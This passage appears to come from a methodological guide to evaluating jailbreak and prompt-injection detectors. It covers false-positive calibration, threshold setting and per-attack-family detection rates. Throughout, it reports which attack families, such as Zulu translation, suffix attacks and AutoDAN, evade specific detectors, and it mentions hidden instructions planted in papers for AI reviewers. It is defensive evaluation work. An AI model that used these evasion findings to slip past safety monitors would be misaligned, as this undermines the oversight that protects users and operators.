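Real user traffic contains some attacks. Alshaalan and Rodrigues cite a range of 3% to 10% for toxic or unsafe inputs in the logs of large deployments, although not all of these are attacks. If a share c of the supposedly benign data consists of attacks, the measured rate is

measured FPR = (1 − c) × FPR + c × TPR

where TPR is the detection rate for those attacks. With c = 3%, a true FPR of 1% and a TPR of 80%, the measured FPR is 3.4%. Better detectors suffer more from this error, because they flag more of the hidden attacks.

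An automatic classifier can filter the data, but it may make the same mistakes as the detector, which would make the detector's FPR look too low. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 300 of 10,000 harmless prompts, an FPR of 3%. A filter wrongly removes 200 of the 10,000, including 150 that the detector also flags. The detector now has 150 false alarms on the remaining 9,800 prompts, so its FPR appears to be about 1.5%.

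Tehabsim and colleagues relied on automatic labels to identify the benign part of WildChat. As a check, they removed prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak and found little change in the results. Obvious attacks therefore probably did not inflate the FPR, but any subtler ones would have stayed in the data.

Reading the alarms by hand is more reliable and often manageable. In the example with 3% attacks, a detector run on 10,000 prompts raises 337 alarms, of which 240 are real attacks. After a reader removes these, 97 false alarms remain among 9,760 prompts, an FPR of 0.99%. The attacks that the detector missed remain in the data but hardly affect the result. Readers may become too suspicious if they know that the detector flagged every prompt they read, so the evaluator should mix in some that it did not flag.

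To check for injections, the reader needs to see the model's full input. Liu and colleagues mention news reports of authors who hid instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, in white text or tiny print. A collection of real papers may therefore contain attacks that are invisible on the printed page, so the reader has to inspect the extracted text.

People can disagree about whether a hard benign prompt is harmless. For example, one of the benign counterparts in the set by Xin and colleagues asks for a Twitter thread on the most common ways people commit suicide, and some services would want an alarm on this request. The evaluator can settle some of these cases in advance with a written policy. For the rest, the evaluator can report the FPR with and without them.

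### Reporting and weighting the rates

An evaluator should report a separate FPR for each workload, with the number of responses behind it. Pooling them into one figure makes the result depend on how many examples of each kind happened to be in the test. A combined FPR is meaningful only if its weights reflect the traffic of a particular service:

overall FPR = w₁ × FPR₁ + w₂ × FPR₂ + …

where each w is the share of benign responses that belongs to that workload.

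Prompt Guard 2's false positive rate (FPR) in LongPIBench was 41% on CVs and 95% on emails. A recruitment service whose traffic is 90% CVs and 10% emails would have an overall FPR of 46%. An email assistant with the opposite mix would have an overall FPR of 90%. The unweighted average over all four tasks, 71%, would be wrong for both services.

A small workload can cause most of the false alarms. The figures below are invented.

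| Workload | Share of benign responses | FPR | False alarms per 100,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90% | 0.5% | 450 |
| Code | 8% | 2% | 160 |
| Agent tasks | 2% | 40% | 800 |
| All | 100% | 1.41% | 1,410 |

An overall false positive rate of 1.41% may be acceptable, but the detector is useless for agent tasks, which produce more than half of the alarms. The operator could turn it off for those tasks or set a separate threshold for them.

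The share of each type of benign prompt should come from the service's own logs. Before launch there are no logs, so the evaluator can calculate the overall false positive rate (FPR) for several plausible mixes. Hard benign prompts should count toward the overall FPR only in proportion to their share of real traffic, which may be very small.

The weights also show where more data would help. With 1,000 benign responses per workload, the overall FPR in the table has a 95% margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points, nearly all of it from chat. Increasing the chat sample to 5,000 would halve the margin, while adding agent tasks would barely change it.

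These margins assume that the responses are independent. In one of Leong's experiments, there were 60 benign sessions, and in 53 of them the agent read its memory before sending, which gives an interval of 78% to 94%. The sessions used only two different sets of stored facts, although they appeared to cover 36 scenarios. With two independent cases instead of 60, the interval is 26% to 99%.

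## Setting the threshold and checking the false positive rate

Once the benign responses are chosen, the evaluator can set the threshold. Detectors often come with a default threshold, but it rarely gives the false positive rate (FPR) that a test needs. *Passing the Test You Trained On* ran fifteen prompt-injection detectors at their default threshold of 0.5 on harmless tool outputs from two agent benchmarks. The detectors' FPRs ranged from 0% to 78.5% on one benchmark and from 0% to 93.1% on the other. In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, Punjabi found that five production classifiers at their default thresholds rejected between 5% and 92% of reworded harmless prompts. Comparing detectors at their defaults therefore partly measures where each developer set the threshold.

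### The procedure

For a target FPR of α and n benign calibration responses, the steps are:

1. Fix everything that affects the score: the model, the scoring length L, the formula and its direction.
2. Score the first L tokens of each calibration response and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
3. Multiply α by n + 1 and round down to a whole number k. The k-th highest score is the threshold.
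4. Freeze the threshold, and count only scores strictly above it as alarms.
5. Score benign responses that had no part in the earlier steps. The share that raises an alarm is the realized FPR.

This threshold is the (1 − α) quantile of the calibration scores, with a small correction. With n = 200 and a target of 1%, k = 2. A new benign response is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking. It raises an alarm if it takes one of the top two, so the chance of a false alarm is 2/201, or 1.0%. Without the correction, exactly 1% of the calibration scores, two out of 200, would lie above the threshold, and the chance would be 3/201, or 1.5%. With 2,000 calibration responses, the two false positive rates differ by only 0.05 percentage points.

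Step 5 measures the FPR by counting false alarms. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) found that the public code for DonkeyRail, an agent guardrail, instead estimated error rates by interpolating between thresholds. For one classifier, the code reported an FPR of 50% at a threshold of 0.5, while counting gave 23 alarms in 1,500 cases, or 1.5%. Counting changed the FPR in 19 of the 21 published configurations.

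### Why the threshold needs its own data

If the evaluator sets the threshold on the same benign responses used to measure the FPR, the reported FPR equals the target by construction, even if the detector would raise far more false alarms on new responses. *Passing the Test You Trained On* set its 1% thresholds this way. One of its test sets had 585 benign outputs, so the five or six highest scores determined the threshold. Even if those outputs were independent, the true FPR could be anywhere from 0.4% to 2.0%, and the detection rate reported "at 1% FPR" could correspond to any FPR in that range.

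The result is even more flattering if the evaluator also uses the attacked responses to choose the threshold, for example by picking the one with the largest gap between detection rate and FPR. Suppose a score carries no information and the test has 100 attacked and 100 benign responses. The two rates are equal on average at a threshold fixed in advance, but at the best threshold chosen afterwards, the detection rate exceeds the FPR by about 8 percentage points on average. With 20 responses in each group, the average gap is 17 points.

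### How far the true rate can be from the target

A separate calibration set removes this bias, but a lucky or unlucky sample can still put the threshold too low or too high. Suppose the n calibration scores are independent and continuous, so that no two are equal. Replace each score with the share of all benign responses that would score higher. These shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the share belonging to the k-th highest score is the true FPR of the threshold. The true FPR is therefore the k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers, which follows a beta distribution:

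true FPR ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k)

Its mean is k/(n + 1), and its standard deviation is close to √(α(1 − α)/(n + 2)).

This result belongs to conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn scores into decisions with a guaranteed error rate. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) states the same distribution and credits it to Vovk. Marques F. (2023) points out in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* that the distribution depends only on the target and the size of the calibration set, so an evaluator can work out the sampling error for any detector before collecting data.

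| Calibration responses | Target FPR | k | Middle 95% of true FPRs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 10 | 2.4% to 8.4% |
| 200 | 1% | 2 | 0.1% to 2.8% |
| 2,000 | 5% | 100 | 4.1% to 6.0% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 20 | 0.6% to 1.5% |

The relative error depends mostly on k. The standard deviation is roughly 1/√k of the target, so a target of 1% requires five times as many responses as a target of 5% for the same relative precision. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests that 1,000 calibration examples are enough for most purposes. At a target of 1%, that leaves a false positive rate between about 0.5% and 1.7%, a range that may be too wide for a busy service.

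Larger calibration sets also made the realized FPR less variable in an experiment with email classifiers. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, repeatedly drew small calibration sets from a pool of 2,000 legitimate emails and used each set to choose a threshold for a target FPR of 1%. The realized FPR had a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points with 100 emails, 0.3 with 500 and 0.2 with 1,000.

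The procedure meets the target FPR only on average, and the true FPR exceeds it in nearly half of all samples. An evaluator who wants to be 95% sure of staying below 1% can set the threshold at the 13th highest of 2,000 benign scores instead of the 20th. This lowers the expected FPR to 0.65%, but the detector will catch fewer attacks. With 200 responses, even the highest score is too low a threshold for 95% confidence, because in 13% of samples none of the 200 scores falls in the top 1% of benign scores.

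The realized FPR has a sampling error of its own, which depends on the number of test responses. The case of zero alarms is worth knowing by heart. If the true FPR is p, the chance of no alarms in n independent responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper 95% bound of

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. It takes 300 benign responses without an alarm to support the claim that the FPR is below 1%. This bound is one-sided, so it is slightly lower than the upper end of a two-sided Wilson interval.

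### Scores with few distinct values

Some detectors produce only a handful of different scores, so the threshold can move only in large steps. Bista and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o to state the probability that an email was phishing. Over about 40,000 emails, Claude gave 11 different values and GPT-4o gave 10. A fine-tuned BERT classifier gave 1,176.

The researchers set two thresholds, each aimed at a false positive rate of 1%. They chose one using a mixed validation set and the other by applying the procedure above to 2,000 legitimate emails.

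| Scorer | FPR, validation threshold | FPR, calibrated | Detection, validation threshold | Detection, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

Emails with the same score always fall on the same side of the threshold. GPT-4o's calibrated threshold gave the same result for every target FPR from 0.1% to 1%, and lowering it one more step would have pushed the FPR above 1%. Only scores strictly above the threshold count as positives, so ties tend to lower the true FPR. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the beta distribution is exact without ties and a bound with them.

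A score with more distinct values recovers some of the lost detection. When Bista and colleagues ran GPT-4o with random sampling and averaged three runs, the number of distinct scores rose from 33 to 105. Detection was 28.5% with one run and 73.2% with three, at an FPR of about 0.5% in both cases. Breaking ties at random also helped, but 17.2% of the decisions then depended on the random draw. These results are for email classifiers, but tied scores have the same effect when a language model rates responses for signs of an attack.

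*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives another bound that allows ties. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true FPR is at most

α + √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

With n = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, the second term is 3 percentage points, which is too large to be useful at a target of 1%. But the inequality behind it holds for all thresholds at once, so it can be used to put an error band around the whole curve of FPR against threshold.

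### Thresholds that fail on other benign data

All these formulas assume that the calibration and test responses come from the same source. To test the effect of using different sources, Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% FPR on 200 curated prompts from Dolly and applied them to 500 real user prompts from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat.

The experiment tested five prompt-stage detectors on four models: MTK, a linear probe trained on MTK's reference prompts, GradSafe, HiddenDetect, and a windowed perplexity baseline. GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients with those of known safe and unsafe prompts, while HiddenDetect uses signals in the hidden states. The table shows the realized false positive rate on ToxicChat.

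| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%. The exception was HiddenDetect on Mistral, at 1.6%.

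Some of this overshoot could be chance, because there were only 200 calibration prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore compared the rates with a one-sided 95% bound of about 9%, the highest rate that sampling error would usually produce if Dolly and the user traffic were interchangeable. Sixteen of the 20 rates in the table exceed this bound. The researchers also calibrated MTK on ToxicChat samples of the same size as the Dolly set, and the FPR was lower than with the Dolly threshold. The problem was therefore the source of the prompts, and a larger Dolly set would not have solved it.

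Part of the explanation for MTK and the probe is that their reference data also draws on Dolly, which lowers the threshold. But windowed perplexity uses no reference data and still reached 12% to 17%, so curated instructions must differ from user traffic in other ways.

The low thresholds also inflated detection. Averaged over attack families, MTK on Llama-2 caught 96.5% of attacks with the Dolly threshold and 57.0% with a threshold from ToxicChat, which brought the FPR to 5.4%. The same change lowered detection from 75.4% to 35.0% for GradSafe on Mistral. For HiddenDetect on Mistral, detection rose from 3.7% to 9.4% because the Dolly threshold had been too strict.

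When the calibration and test prompts came from the same source, false positive rates stayed reasonably close to the target, even at 1%. With about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts for calibration and 500 others for the test, the 20 realized rates ranged from 0.4% to 2.0%, or two to ten false alarms. Chance alone would produce roughly that range.

Bista and colleagues give a limit on how much a change of source can raise the FPR. If no set of benign inputs differs in probability by more than ε between the two sources, the expected FPR is at most α + ε. MTK's FPR of 27.2% on Mistral therefore implies that the probability of drawing an input that MTK flags differs by about 20 percentage points or more between Dolly and ToxicChat. The evaluator rarely knows ε in advance, so the limit is more useful for explaining an overshoot than for preventing one.

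Prompt-injection detectors have the same problem. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set thresholds for three of them at a 1% false positive rate on 399 harmless prompts. With those thresholds fixed, the detectors flagged 46%, 19% and 13% of 339 harmless prompts that contain words typical of injections. Those prompts are deliberately difficult, but ProtectAI-v2, which flagged 46% of them, also flagged 40% of clean emails and tables.

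A threshold can also be too strict on new data. Biswas calibrated a language model judge in the same way, and it flagged only 0.1% of the clean emails and tables. But it missed 80.5% of the injections that tried to change the model's behaviour, even though its AUROC on them was 0.91. A realized FPR far below the target is therefore another reason to recalibrate.

Xiao tested DonkeyRail at the output stage, where it scores an agent's reply by how closely its wording matches the records the agent has read, because a reply that spreads an injection may copy it. Two models, gpt-6-luna and gpt-6.1-sol, each wrote 192 harmless replies for calibration and 192 for testing. Each model's threshold was just above its fourth-highest calibration score, so at most three of its calibration replies could raise an alarm. None did, so each model's top four scores must have been tied.

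The thresholds did not keep the false positive rate at its target on the test replies, which came from new request templates and record formats. DonkeyRail flagged 15 of luna's benign replies (7.8%) and 69 of sol's (35.9%). The higher threshold also reduced detection. Of the 19 luna replies that had passed a working injection on to other agents, DonkeyRail caught 1, down from 11. In an earlier run where calibration and test replies shared templates, the calibrated threshold produced no false alarms on the test replies.

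Part of the overshoot may arise because the 192 replies in the calibration set used only 24 request templates. If replies to the same template get similar scores, the threshold is at best the highest of 24 independent scores. The 95% upper bound on the true FPR, calculated as for zero alarms, is then about 12%, even for replies from the same source as the calibration set. Luna's 7.8% is within this bound, but sol's 35.9% is far above it.

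The remedy in all these cases is to calibrate on the kind of traffic the result is meant to describe.

### Combining several scores

Some detectors compute several scores and raise an alarm if any of them crosses its own threshold. If three scores each have an FPR of 5%, the total FPR can reach 15%, just as repeated checks during generation add false alarms. Setting each threshold for an FPR of α/3 keeps the total within α however the scores are correlated, because the probability of at least one false alarm is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. The three rates can differ as long as they add up to α.

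Dividing the allowed false positive rate (FPR) equally among three scores lowers detection when only one of them responds to the attack. Suppose an attack raises one normally distributed score by two standard deviations and leaves the other two unchanged. This score detects 64% of attacks when used alone at 5% FPR. With only a third of that FPR, its threshold rises from 1.64 to 2.13 standard deviations and it detects 45%. The other two scores add only a few detections by chance.

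The diffusion-model detector in *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* combines three signals in this way. They are the initial ratio of refusal to compliance probabilities and two measures of how fast the predictions change. When each signal's threshold was set for a 5% FPR, the total FPR on 450 benign prompts was about 14%. When each was set for a third of the 5% target, the total was 5.1%. The small excess is probably due to rounding, since a third of 5% of 450 is 7.5 prompts.

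The table shows the detection rates on Dream-7B. PAD is a template attack like DIJA, but it scatters connecting phrases through the response area. Anchoring inserts harmful tokens after generation has begun.

| Attack | Best single signal at 5% FPR | All three, total FPR 5.1% |
|---|---|---|
| PAD | 94% | 85% |
| Harmful request, no jailbreak | 84% | 78% |
| DIJA | 63% | 56% |
| Anchoring | 93% | 94% |

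Detection fell for the three attacks that mainly one signal picks up, but not for anchoring, which two signals detect well. The combined detector still caught more than half of the cases of every attack, while each signal alone caught 26% or less of at least one attack.

Dividing α among several scores wastes some of the false positive budget when the scores tend to raise false alarms on the same responses. The evaluator can avoid this by subtracting each score's benign mean, dividing by its benign standard deviation, and calibrating the largest result as a single score. In the diffusion experiment, this used the full 10% budget instead of about 9%. Detection rose only slightly, for example from 21.4% to 22.4% for DIJA on LLaDA-8B, because the scores rarely raised false alarms on the same prompts.

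Learned weights helped more in that case, where a logistic regression trained on labelled examples detected 53.7% of the DIJA attacks on LLaDA-8B. Two of the three signals respond to DIJA in the wrong direction, so giving them two thirds of the budget achieves almost nothing. A regression can reverse their signs. On Dream-7B, however, the regression lowered detection of PAD from 91.2% to 78.0%. It also needs examples of the attacks, so its results are weaker evidence about attacks it has not seen. The means, standard deviations and weights are part of the score, so the evaluator has to fix them before calibrating.

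### A constructed example

The numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator tests an output-stage detector at L = 128 with a target FPR of 1%. The evaluator has 2,000 benign responses for calibration and another 2,000 for the test, all drawn independently from the same mix of workloads. Since 0.01 × 2,001 is 20.01, the threshold is the 20th highest calibration score, and 19 calibration responses lie above it.

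The detector raises 31 false alarms on the 2,000 benign test outputs, a realized FPR of 1.55%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 1.1% to 2.2%. The interval excludes the 1% target, so the true FPR at this threshold is probably above it.

Getting 31 false alarms doesn't mean the evaluator has made a mistake, because the threshold and the alarm count both vary by chance. According to *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022), the count then follows a beta-binomial distribution, under which 31 or more alarms occur in about 6% of tests with no fault. An evaluator who treated the threshold as exact would calculate about 1% and might start looking for a fault that isn't there. The 31 flagged responses are still worth reading, because if most of them come from one workload, the two benign sets may have been less alike than intended.

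The evaluator should keep the threshold and report the measured FPR of 1.55%, along with its interval and the 1% target. Any detection rate at this threshold should be reported as the rate at a 1.55% FPR. Raising the threshold until only 20 test responses exceed it would make the measured FPR match the target, but it would also turn the test set into a second calibration set, leaving no held-out data to check the new threshold.

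If the service needs an FPR of 1%, the evaluator can pool all 4,000 benign responses and take the 40th highest score as a new threshold. This will be higher than the old threshold, because 50 of the pooled responses score above the old one. For 95% of thresholds set this way, the true FPR is between about 0.7% and 1.3%. The evaluator then has to measure the detection rate again at the new threshold and check the FPR on fresh benign responses.

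## Reporting detection for each attack type

After fixing the threshold, the evaluator counts the alarms among the attacked responses separately for each attack family. Many papers instead report an AUROC for each family, which needs no threshold. But a detector can have a high AUROC on a family and still miss nearly all of the attacked responses in it at a false positive rate (FPR) that a service could accept.

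### Why a high AUROC can go with a low detection rate

AUROC equals the average detection rate (TPR) over all false positive rates (FPRs) from 0% to 100%. Few services could tolerate an FPR above 5%, so about 95% of the range being averaged corresponds to thresholds that few would use. In the extreme case, a detector that catches no attacks at FPRs below 5% and all of them at higher FPRs has an AUROC of 0.95, even though it is useless at any threshold with an FPR below 5%.

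Tehabsim and colleagues found a real case close to this extreme. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 for the suffix attack SAA, but with its threshold set to give a 5% FPR on real user prompts, it detected 11.4% of the SAA prompts.

Suppose instead that the attacked and benign scores followed two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and that their means were d standard deviations apart. Then

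AUROC = Φ(d/√2) and TPR at 5% FPR = Φ(d − 1.645)

An AUROC of 0.942 gives d = 2.22 and a TPR of about 72%. The table compares this model with the measured rates.

| Realized FPR | TPR, normal model | TPR, MTK on SAA |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 51% | 0% |
| 5.4% | 73% | 11.4% |
| 7.6% | 79% | 100% |

Detection jumps from 11.4% to 100% because the SAA scores are clustered. There were 500 SAA prompts and 500 benign test prompts, so raising the false positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% adds 11 false alarms and 443 detections. Nearly nine tenths of the attacks scored in a narrow band that held only 11 benign prompts. If all the attacks had the same score, detection could only be 0% or 100%.

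A clustered family behaves almost like a single example, so the usual interval for a detection rate overstates how precisely the rate is known. For 57 detections out of 500, the 95% Wilson interval is 8.9% to 14.5%, but this treats the threshold as exact. With about 1,000 calibration prompts and a target FPR of 5%, the true FPR can lie between about 3.7% and 6.4%, and a small shift within that range might change the SAA result completely. On Llama-3, by contrast, MTK's failure to detect SAA was stable. It detected 0.2% of SAA there, despite an AUROC of 0.918.

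MTK is a prompt-stage detector, but the same arithmetic applies to outputs, where clustering could be worse. Models often refuse in stock phrases, so an attack family that mostly fails may produce hundreds of responses whose first L tokens are nearly the same.

AUROC can also rank detectors in the wrong order. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of Prompt Guard, another prompt-stage detector, on a private set of English jailbreaks and benign prompts.

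| Version | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.98 | 97.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.995 | 88.7% |

The larger Prompt Guard 2 has the lowest AUROC and the highest detection rate. The few attacks it misses must score below many benign prompts. That lowers the AUROC, but the detection rate at a fixed threshold doesn't depend on how far below the threshold a missed attack scores. The normal model predicts that Prompt Guard 1 would detect about 79% of the attacks, but it detected 21.2%. For the larger Prompt Guard 2, the prediction is about 72% and the actual rate is 97.5%, so the normal model can overestimate or underestimate detection.

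A TPR at a fixed FPR still depends on the attacks and benign prompts used to measure it, so a report should name both alongside the rate. Piet and colleagues measured a TPR of 86.9% at 1% FPR for Prompt Guard on their own collection of jailbreaks and user prompts, though they may have tested a different version of the detector.

### Twelve families at two false positive rates

The next table shows MTK's results at a target FPR of 5% for seven of the twelve families that Tehabsim and colleagues tested. The realized FPR was 5.4% on Llama-2 and 4.8% on Mistral.

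| Family | Method | AUROC, Llama-2 | TPR, Llama-2 | AUROC, Mistral | TPR, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJP | Jailbreaks shared by users | 0.981 | 96% | 0.985 | 94% |
| AutoDAN | Evolved templates | 0.969 | 94% | 0.925 | 11% |
| PAIR | Rewriting by another model | 0.936 | 77% | 0.977 | 91% |
| DrAttack | Decomposition | 0.922 | 58% | 0.928 | 12% |
| JailJudge | Prompts from a benchmark for judges | 0.895 | 55% | 0.918 | 55% |
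| SAA | Suffixes | 0.942 | 11% | 0.981 | 100% |
| Zulu | Translation | 0.902 | 3% | 0.958 | 69% |
| Mean of all twelve | | 0.935 | 57% | 0.943 | 61% |

The means for the two models are four points apart, but MTK misses different attacks on each. On Llama-2, it caught nearly all AutoDAN prompts and almost none of the prompts translated into Zulu. On Mistral, it missed most AutoDAN prompts and caught most of the Zulu ones. AUROC is a poor guide to these differences. On Llama-2, JailJudge has a slightly lower AUROC than Zulu but a detection rate 16 times as high.

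Detection fell sharply for every detector when the target was lowered from 5% to 1%. The table gives the mean TPR over the twelve families at each target.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 57.0% → 12.5% | 74.2% → 17.4% | 60.8% → 16.0% | 55.4% → 36.9% |
| Linear probe | 70.5% → 36.3% | 68.3% → 41.6% | 50.6% → 28.6% | 40.3% → 18.8% |
| GradSafe | 69.7% → 22.0% | 64.6% → 20.0% | 35.0% → 17.8% | 41.0% → 21.3% |
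| HiddenDetect | 48.8% → 7.9% | 8.5% → 1.2% | 9.4% → 0.8% | 52.9% → 26.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 25.2% → 17.1% | 23.3% → 16.0% | 21.3% → 12.3% | 12.1% → 8.5% |

At the 1% target, no detector that reads the model's internal state had a mean detection rate above 41.6%. MTK on Llama-3 had the highest mean AUROC in the experiment, 0.962, but detected 17.4% of attacked outputs. MTK's detection rate for SAA on Mistral fell from 100% at the 5% target to 0.2% at the 1% target.

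These figures are not a ranking of the detectors, because Tehabsim and colleagues had to port GradSafe to three of the models and adapt HiddenDetect, and because the realized FPRs differ. At the 1% target, the realized FPR was 2.0% for MTK's 36.9% on Vicuna and 0.4% for the linear probe's 41.6% on Llama-3.

Results for each attack family matter even for a detector with a poor average, such as windowed perplexity. Its mean AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.60, but it caught every SAA prompt at both targets on three of the four models. On those models, no internal detector caught more than 0.2% of SAA prompts at the 1% target. An operator who chose detectors by mean AUROC would discard the only one of the five that catches this attack.

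A full ROC curve for one attack family doesn't show how well a detector performs on the others. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which introduced MTK, reports AUROCs for ten attacks but gives detection rates at several FPRs for only one of them, the suffix attack GCG. MTK detected 93% of GCG attacks at 5% FPR, 74% at 1% and 19% at 0.1%. These figures would not lead a reader to expect a detection rate near zero for SAA.

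Averaging AUROCs over attacks can also conceal a failure. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a mean AUROC of 0.73 over five attacks for each of two detectors for LLaVA, a model that takes images as well as text. JailGuard, which compares the model's responses to altered copies of the input, had a lowest AUROC of 0.62. GradSafe had a lowest AUROC of 0.06, on an attack called UMK, and an AUROC of 1.00 on another attack. The paper makes this difference obvious by printing the minimum beside the mean, which takes one extra column.

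### Poor ranking and good ranking

A low detection rate can result from a badly chosen threshold or from scores that don't separate attacks from benign prompts, and AUROC helps to distinguish the two. On Llama-3, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.586 for SAA, so it barely separated the attack from benign prompts, and no threshold would make it useful for this family. HiddenDetect's AUROC for SAA on the same model was 0.09, so the attacks nearly always scored lower than the benign prompts.

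MTK's misses on SAA are different because the attacks scored higher than more than 90% of benign prompts, but not higher than the top 5%, which determine the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues call this an operating-point failure, and it was common in their experiment. Of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model, 11 had at least one family of 50 or more prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.85 and a TPR below 20% at the 5% target. Leaving out SAA reduces the number of combinations to nine, and Zulu accounts for eight of them.

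If detection is low because the score ranks attacks poorly against benign prompts, the detector needs a different score. If the ranking is good, an operator could accept a higher FPR, which would be 7.6% for SAA on Llama-2. It may be better to read the benign prompts that outscore the attack, because if most of them come from one workload, a separate threshold for that workload might recover the lost detections without worsening results elsewhere.

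An evaluator can plot TPR against FPR for each attack family, with FPR on a logarithmic scale so that the range below 5% is readable. If the curve is steep near the chosen threshold, a small change in FPR would change the reported TPR a lot. An evaluator can also report partial AUROC, the area under only the low-FPR part of the curve. This excludes thresholds nobody would use, but it still averages over several thresholds, while an operator runs the detector at only one.

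### How results change with the reference examples

Some detectors score an input by comparing it with stored examples, and their results can depend on which examples the developer picked. MTK stores 800 benign and 800 harmful prompts. At each layer of the model, it finds the k benign examples nearest to the new prompt (k is 10 by default) and averages their positions in a ranking of all 1,600 examples by distance:

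r = (k + 1)/2 + (m₁ + … + mₖ)/k

Here mⱼ is the number of harmful examples nearer than the j-th nearest benign one. If the ten nearest benign examples are all nearer than every harmful one, r is 5.5. An anomaly detector trained on benign prompts then checks for unusual values of r across the layers. Replacing a few harmful examples can change the counts, and therefore the score of the same prompt.

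Tehabsim and colleagues reran the released code with 50 random seeds. On Mistral, detection of SAA ranged from 0% to 100% with a median of 30%, while the mean AUROC over all attack families changed little. The seed affects which examples are stored, which attacks enter the test, and how the anomaly detector trains. When they redrew only the stored examples and held the other two constant, detection still ranged from 0% to 100%.

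The seeds configured in the released code gave unusually good results, ranking first by mean AUROC for three models and second for Llama-2. Anyone who runs the code as released will therefore get results close to its best. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how the developers chose the seeds, and they caution that the variation between reference sets did not consistently exceed the uncertainty from sampling prompts.

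To find out whether particular examples cause the changes, they replaced 200 of the harmful examples with prompts built like SAA attacks, none of which appeared in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts. They retrained the anomaly detector and reset the threshold each time. Each entry below gives the TPR for SAA, then the mean TPR for the other eleven families, averaged over three sets of examples.

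| Replacement | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% / 61% | 0% / 79% | 44% / 47% | 1% / 56% |
| Ordinary harmful prompts | 0% / 56% | 0% / 79% | 36% / 42% | 1% / 56% |
| SAA-like prompts | 71% / 56% | 100% / 73% | 32% / 10% | 100% / 49% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the SAA-like examples raised detection of SAA from about zero to 100% and lowered detection of the other families by six or seven points. On Llama-2, detection of the other families fell about as much with ordinary replacements, so the SAA-like examples probably did not cause that drop. On Mistral, the SAA-like examples slightly lowered detection of SAA and lowered detection of the other families from 42% under the control to 10%.

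Errors in the reference data can affect detection results. On Llama-2, three of the stored harmful examples were formatting errors from the source dataset. Across the 50 seeds, the AUROC for SAA rose with the number of these errors in the reference set (rank correlation 0.83), and replacing them with ordinary harmful prompts lowered the AUROC.

An evaluator can measure this sensitivity by redrawing the reference set several times, resetting the threshold each time, and reporting the median and range of the TPR for each family. Output-stage detectors that compare responses with stored examples and classifiers that depend on a small training set could have the same weakness, but this experiment did not test them. If a developer adds examples of one family after seeing the results, the report should mark that family as one with added examples and show the change in TPR for all the others.

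### Three families in the constructed example

The output-stage detector in the constructed example had a realized FPR of 1.55% at L = 128, against a target of 1%. The evaluator now applies the same threshold to 250 responses from each of three attack families. The detector flags 240 responses to role-play templates, 190 to persuasion and 15 to translated requests.

The detection rates, with 95% Wilson intervals, are 96% (92.8% to 97.8%) for role-play, 76% (70.3% to 80.9%) for persuasion and 6% (3.7% to 9.7%) for translation. Across all three attack types, the detector flagged 445 of 750 responses, or 59% (56% to 63%). This pooled interval is narrow, but the rate for each attack type is well outside it.

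Like a pooled FPR, the mean depends on the mix of responses in the test. If the test had 500 role-play responses instead of 250, with the same detection rates, the mean would be 69%. If 80% of the attacks on a service were translations and the rest were split equally between the other two families, the detector would catch only 22% of attacks. Attackers who notice that translation evades the detector will use it more, so a report that gives a mean should also give the lowest family rate beside it.

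Even the 6% detection rate for translation is above the FPR of 1.55%, so the detector responds a little to these attacks. If a family's detection rate equaled the FPR, the detector would flag it no more often than ordinary traffic.

The more attack families a report covers, the more likely it is that at least one interval misses the true rate by chance. If the results are independent, the probability that all the 95% intervals contain their true rates is 86% for three families and 54% for twelve. Calculating each of the twelve intervals at 99.6% keeps the chance that any of them misses at about 5%. The lowest of twelve measured rates is also likely to be somewhat too low, for the same reason that the best of several lengths looks too good.

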